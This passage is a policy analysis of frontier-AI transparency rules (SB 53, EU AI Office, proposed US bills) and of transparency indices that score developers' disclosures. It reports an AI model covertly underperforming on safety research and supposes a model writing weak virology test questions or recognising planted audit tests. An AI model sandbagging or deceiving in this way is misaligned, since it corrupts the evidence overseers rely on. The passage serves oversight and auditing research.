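SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. These employees can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have the power to investigate, and the company can't use a contract to stop them. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

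Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and senior managers normally hear about the reports every quarter, so they would struggle to claim later that they had not been told.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The head of biosecurity clearly qualifies. An engineer who runs the computing cluster and knows that the compute figure is false probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor who graded the virology test. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law, but she would need to know that a false compute figure could be illegal. It would be simpler to extend SB 53's protection to anyone who works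 on a frontier model, whether they are paid directly or through another firm.

The AI Office's whistleblower tool is a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. An engineer in San Francisco could use it to send a tip, though she might struggle to enforce European protections against a Californian employer.

Whistleblowers can point officials to the right document. The AI Office has no reason to ask for Heron's electricity bills unless it hears from the engineer who saw them. Whistleblowers can also be mistaken, or angry with a manager, so officials have to check their claims like anyone else's.

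### Whether SB 53 is worth having without routine checks

Critics of relying on disclosure argue that a company's account of itself is weak evidence, however detailed. Brundage and colleagues write that transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust, because many important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. They compare relying on companies' own accounts to letting them grade their own homework. SB 53 is open to this criticism, since no official routinely inspects a developer's records and legislators dropped the audits they had planned.

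The Carnegie report, published on November 10, 2026, defends SB 53 as a "critical first step". It argues that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate early, but that people may be harmed if governments wait for better evidence. In the report's account, SB 53 addresses this dilemma by getting companies to produce the evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

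The report says that, in addition to the law, California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The two sides therefore disagree less about the goal than about how much disclosure helps before there is a system for checking it.

The argument for a first step is strongest when the disclosures are incomplete but honest. Lawmakers can learn a lot from ten companies' accounts of how they set risk tiers, even if some are thin. The argument is much weaker if the disclosures are false, because the next law would rest on bad evidence. If Heron's developer and two of its rivals falsely reported virology scores safely below their risk tiers, a legislature might reasonably conclude that biological risk could wait.

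California could guard against this without a full audit system by checking a few randomly chosen claims in depth every year. Companies wouldn't know which of their claims the state would test, so they would have to be careful with all of them. The state would need technical staff or a contract with an outside evaluator, but a handful of checks would cost far less than auditing every developer.

### What Washington would see, and when

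The US government already sees some models before the public does. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to top models up to 30 days before release. The government could therefore get access to Heron 2, on sale from July 1, 2027, on June 1 at the earliest, 137 days after the company's own staff started using it. Federal experts could rerun the virology test in those 30 days, but they would learn little about how the company reviews changes to its code.

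The framework is less voluntary than it sounds. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so the public can't tell how well it works. If a federal test contradicted a company's published report, people outside the government and the company might never know.

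Members of Congress have put forward three larger proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how close officials would get to the company:

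- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let officials see how a model did in evaluations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards to judge the results against.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Officials would have to see enough to decide, and the company would have to wait for them.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

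The SAFE AI Act would do the most to verify documents. An evaluator who worked in Heron's offices could notice in February 2027 that staff were skipping reviews, and might hear the head of biosecurity object. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties, which would give them a financial reason to find faults early. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, a year after Heron 2 went on sale. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to share its views, so the government would need to rotate them.

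The MONITOR Act would catch a false test score more reliably than a report filed on release day, because the company couldn't sell the model until officials were satisfied. It would be less effective for models used inside the company, because approval tied to release would come too late or never happen.

### Evidence that AI systems produce

Regulators and auditors will increasingly have to check evidence that AI systems helped produce. A developer may use one model to write test questions, a second to grade the answers and a third to search thousands of transcripts for signs of deception. Outsiders use AI for such work too, including the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive for auditors to read directly.

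This makes it possible to check far more than people could read, but it also means that a false statement can get into a safety record without anyone at the company intending it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. Suppose a model like that wrote Heron 2's virology test and made the questions poor indicators of dangerous ability. The company would honestly report a low score, and its report would pass every check aimed at catching dishonest people.

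Rerunning the same test wouldn't help either, because the fault is in the questions. An auditor would need people to write some new questions, and would need to know which parts of the original evidence came from a model. Developers should therefore record, for each important result, which model did which part of the work and how much of it a person checked. None of the items listed for the EU model report directly covers this, although the description of how a model is used to build or supervise other models comes close.

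An auditor can also measure how reliable an AI reviewer is by planting known problems. Suppose the auditor hides 50 transcripts of clear misbehaviour among the thousands that a model is searching, and the model flags 40 of them. It has missed one in five, so if it also flagged 12 genuine problems, the true number is probably about 15:

12 ÷ (40 ÷ 50) = 15

The estimate is too low if the planted problems are easier to spot than the real ones, or if the model recognises them as a test. It can also hide differences between kinds of problem. A model might catch almost every case of fraud but overlook transcripts in which another model deceived its developer, so the auditor should plant several kinds of problem and report the catch rate for each.

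An auditor's AI reviewer would be safer if it came from a different developer than the model under review, because two versions of the same model are likely to share blind spots. But only a few companies make models good enough for this work, and they compete with one another. Heron's developer may not want a rival's model reading its most sensitive transcripts, even if the auditor runs it on an isolated machine. For the few results that decide whether a model is released, a person should still read a random sample of the original transcripts before seeing the AI reviewer's conclusions.

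## How complete the documents are, and whether they change anything

Researchers have measured in some detail how much developers disclose, but they have little data on whether the documents are accurate, and mostly individual cases on whether anyone acts on them. A count of disclosures would rate 200 pages of false statements above two accurate pages, and it would not show whether anyone had read either.

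### Scoring companies out of 100

The most detailed measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other American universities. Its third and latest edition came out in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before the AI Office could impose fines. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

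The index has 100 indicators, and a company scores one point or none on each. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model (such as data, labour and computation), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects afterwards. A company earns one point for naming its five largest sources of licensed data, for example, and another for testing the model's risks before release and publishing the results at launch. Vague answers earn nothing. In earlier editions, any clear description of several capabilities earned a point, but a company must now list the ones it specifically trained the model to have.

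For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to write a report answering every question, and seven agreed (30%, down from 74% a year earlier). One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers used public material to write reports for six more companies themselves.

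Two researchers then scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. Each company had a week to respond to its initial score. On average, companies corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by nearly ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the exercise.

A company gets a point for answering the question, whether or not the answer is true. Heron 2's developer would get the same point for publishing the false virology score of 45% as for publishing the true score of 61%.

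### Why the average fell

The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. The table shows each company's score in the last two editions.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
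| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Not scored | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | Researchers |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. The largest falls were at Mistral (37 points), Meta (29) and OpenAI (14).

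Much of the 17-point fall in the average came from a change in which companies were scored. The four companies added in 2025 averaged 21.5, and the top scorer of 2024, with 85, wasn't included. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell six points, from about 55 to about 49.

Even those six points are hard to interpret, because the questions changed too. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers reworked the rest, often making them stricter, so a company that disclosed as much as before could easily have lost points.

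Who wrote the report also matters. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54, while those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. Secretive companies are probably less willing to take part, but outsiders also can't report facts that a company has never published. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. It also switched its flagship from an open-weight model to a closed-weight one, so its 37-point fall has at least three possible causes.

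The best evidence of a real decline comes from the few questions that stayed the same. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, and in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Wan and colleagues also say Meta partly regressed, because it used to give the number of chips it trained on and now gives the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours. Meta's change is arguably an improvement, because a reader can roughly estimate training compute from chip-hours, but not from the number of chips without knowing how long they ran.

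### What companies leave out

Companies disclosed least about training data, compute, and what happens after release. On average, they earned 15% of the points for the size and make-up of their data, 25% for how much people use the model and for what, 26% for compute, and 29% for the model's impact. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact. On average, companies scored much higher on acceptable use policies (69%) and on advice and tools for making the model safer in customers' products (75%).

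Twelve companies published test results on what their models could do, but only four published results from risk tests at release, and three reported how well their safeguards worked. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

Companies give several reasons for withholding information, besides the copyright and trade-secret worries behind the thin training-data summaries. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google was more specific, saying that details of its data could help someone poison the data, that compute and architecture figures could help rivals reverse-engineer its models, and that the industry had no standard way to report environmental impact.

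IBM earned all 34 points for data, compute and other resources, which Wan and colleagues take as a sign that secrecy is largely a choice. They are right that disclosure is possible, but IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, and a company that has spent far more on a frontier model has more to lose by explaining how it built it. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the index covers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged only 38. So the best documentation in the index mostly describes models that regulators have less reason to worry about.

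Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee good documentation. Developers with open-weight flagship models averaged 50, compared with 35 for the others. Within the open-weight group, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30.

Business model was a better guide to a company's score. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, and the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products, so they have more reason to ask about training data and test results before buying. The scoring rules may also help these companies a little, because a developer that lacks a piece of information can still earn the point by saying so and naming who has it. IBM and Writer earned 80% and 100% of the points on usage, although both said they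 lacked key information about how customers use their models.

### A cheaper score from language models

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) tried to automate this kind of scoring. They first looked at 100 model cards on Hugging Face and documents for five leading models, and found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, which makes cards hard to compare.

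They then scored 50 models for less than $3 in total. Software searched the web for information on each topic, and three language models rated what it found as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, with the majority deciding. Safety tests count for 25% of the final score, critical risks such as weapons and child safety for 20%, and training data for 15%. The biggest gap was in tests for deception, where the models lost 148 of a possible 200 points (four per model).

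The emphasis on safety is useful, but the scores should be read with caution. Mamirov and colleagues don't report checking the language models' ratings against human ratings. They describe 23 subsections, but their table lists 36. They also rate xAI at about 80%, whereas the index gave it 14 out of 100.

Some of that gap may reflect newer xAI models and different priorities, since a company that writes a lot about refusals and jailbreaks will do better in the Atlas than in the index. Error could also explain some of it. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to help gather information on six companies, and it sometimes returned material that looked relevant but wasn't. It was still worth using, because for five of the six companies it found more information that the human team had missed than the team found that it had missed. People should probably use software to search for information but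 do the scoring themselves.

### Late and missing documents

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later. It had called the launch experimental and said the card would come when the model was generally available, which is a weak reason to wait once the public can use the model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report, although it had written one for Llama 2.

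xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card at all, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Critics accused the company of not testing the model for dangerous abilities. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called that "false", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. He may have been right, but nobody outside the company could check without a card.

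SB 53 has required transparency reports for such releases since January 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, gives methods and results for tests on weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and also covers loss of control. The law may not be the reason, since xAI had already published a card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. xAI says the primary purpose of its Grok 4.5 card is to detail the model's capabilities. A developer can meet the law's requirements in another document, but a reader looking for risks would not expect to start with that one.

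In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, the company promised to give each new model a separate rating, on a scale of three risk tiers, for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, which used OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI replied that the older framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the new one explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It also said it is confident that it complies with SB 53.

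That explanation might be adequate for cyberattacks, which both frameworks cover. It is less convincing for loss of control, because the older framework has no assessment for it, according to the Midas Project's complaint. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by including a four-line table in each card.

The EU's training-data summaries are the clearest case of documents appearing as enforcement approached. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found four. By August 7, five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 and found 20 still missing, not counting those for older models, which have until August 2027 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab's running list, *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, has since grown to 64.

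Quality improved much less than quantity. The lab mostly gave the August summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. None listed the websites the company had crawled, although the template calls for them. Most companies said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version, so a publisher couldn't check whether its pages were included. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax.

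OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act. The page had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab that graded the summaries accepts that Sol might not need its own if it is closely based on Luna. The grades reflect the lab's reading of the Act and the Commission's guidance, and the AI Office may accept less.

### Whether the documents are accurate

No comparable score exists for accuracy, partly because companies rarely publish what an outsider would need to repeat their tests. In the 2025 index, two of the 13 companies released the code and prompts for their capability tests, only IBM did so for its risk tests, and none did so for tests of safeguards.

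Outsiders have found individual problems, such as the weaknesses that a METR researcher found in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. But people investigate where they expect problems or where a company gives them access, so these cases can't show how often documents are wrong. To measure that, someone would have to check a random sample of claims. If 45 of 50 randomly chosen claims were accurate, the true share of accurate claims would probably be between 79% and 96%. That estimate would be rough, but far better than anything available now.

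### Whether disclosure changes what developers do

Rules and rankings change what companies write. In the 2024 index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use that year but then stopped. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

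A few changes come closer to affecting what companies do. For example, Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, which is one of the four risks that the EU's Code requires companies to address. If Google now tests for manipulation and holds back a model that does badly, the Code will have made a difference, but the addition to the framework doesn't show that this has happened.

It is hard to draw conclusions by comparing what a company did before and after it published a policy or became subject to a law. Anthropic writes that much of its SB 53 framework reflects practices it has followed for years. A comparison of Anthropic before and after the law might therefore find no change, even if the law later stopped it from abandoning those practices under commercial pressure.

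xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and broke it almost immediately when it released Grok Code Fast 1, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. Publishing the policy was evidently not enough to make xAI follow it. SB 53 has since made such policies binding, so the case doesn't show how xAI would behave now.

People outside the companies sometimes act on what they read. The Midas Project built its complaint by comparing OpenAI's framework with its system cards, and the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after both disclosed that their models had attacked other organisations. These cases show that a document can start an inquiry, but not how often that happens, because system cards that have no effect rarely make the news. They also don't show that the companies released safer models as a result.

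### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Economists have studied disclosure in other fields for much longer, and a famous example is restaurant hygiene. In January 1998, Los Angeles County started giving restaurants letter grades to display after inspections. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and found that the grades had cut admissions by about 20%. Inspection scores also rose, and customers took more notice of hygiene.

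This design can separate the effect of the grades from statewide trends, but only if illness in Los Angeles would otherwise have followed the same path as in the rest of the state. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader argued that it wouldn't have in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades arrived, so admissions there were likely to fall anyway. They ran the same comparison on other southern counties, which hadn't changed their grading, and found the same apparent benefit.

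The re-analysis removes the best evidence that the grades kept people out of hospital, but it doesn't prove that grades are useless. They may still have made some kitchens cleaner, although higher inspection scores could also mean more lenient inspectors. Ho, who knows how easily a study can overstate the benefits of disclosure, now sits on the transparency index's advisory board.

Restaurants should be an easier case for disclosure than AI. An inspector decides a restaurant's grade, whereas an AI developer writes its own system card. Diners can read a letter in a window and go next door, but nobody can take in a system card at a glance. Diners also protect themselves by avoiding a dirty restaurant. If a frontier model helps someone attack a water company, most of the victims will never have been the developer's customers, so they could not have protected themselves by refusing to buy. For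 severe risks, disclosure probably has to work through regulators, insurers and the developer's own staff.

Researchers will struggle to run even the Los Angeles comparison on frontier AI. The largest American developers all come under SB 53, and companies below the revenue threshold differ from them in too many other ways for a fair comparison. With only about ten companies to study, one serious incident just before a law took effect could make the law look successful, as the salmonella outbreak did for the grades.

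A more realistic start would be for companies to state in each model report whether any test result delayed the release, restricted who could use the model or led to a new safeguard. An outside evaluator who had seen the result could confirm this. Researchers could then count how often testing changed a release, though they still wouldn't know whether the company would have made the same decision without having to report it.
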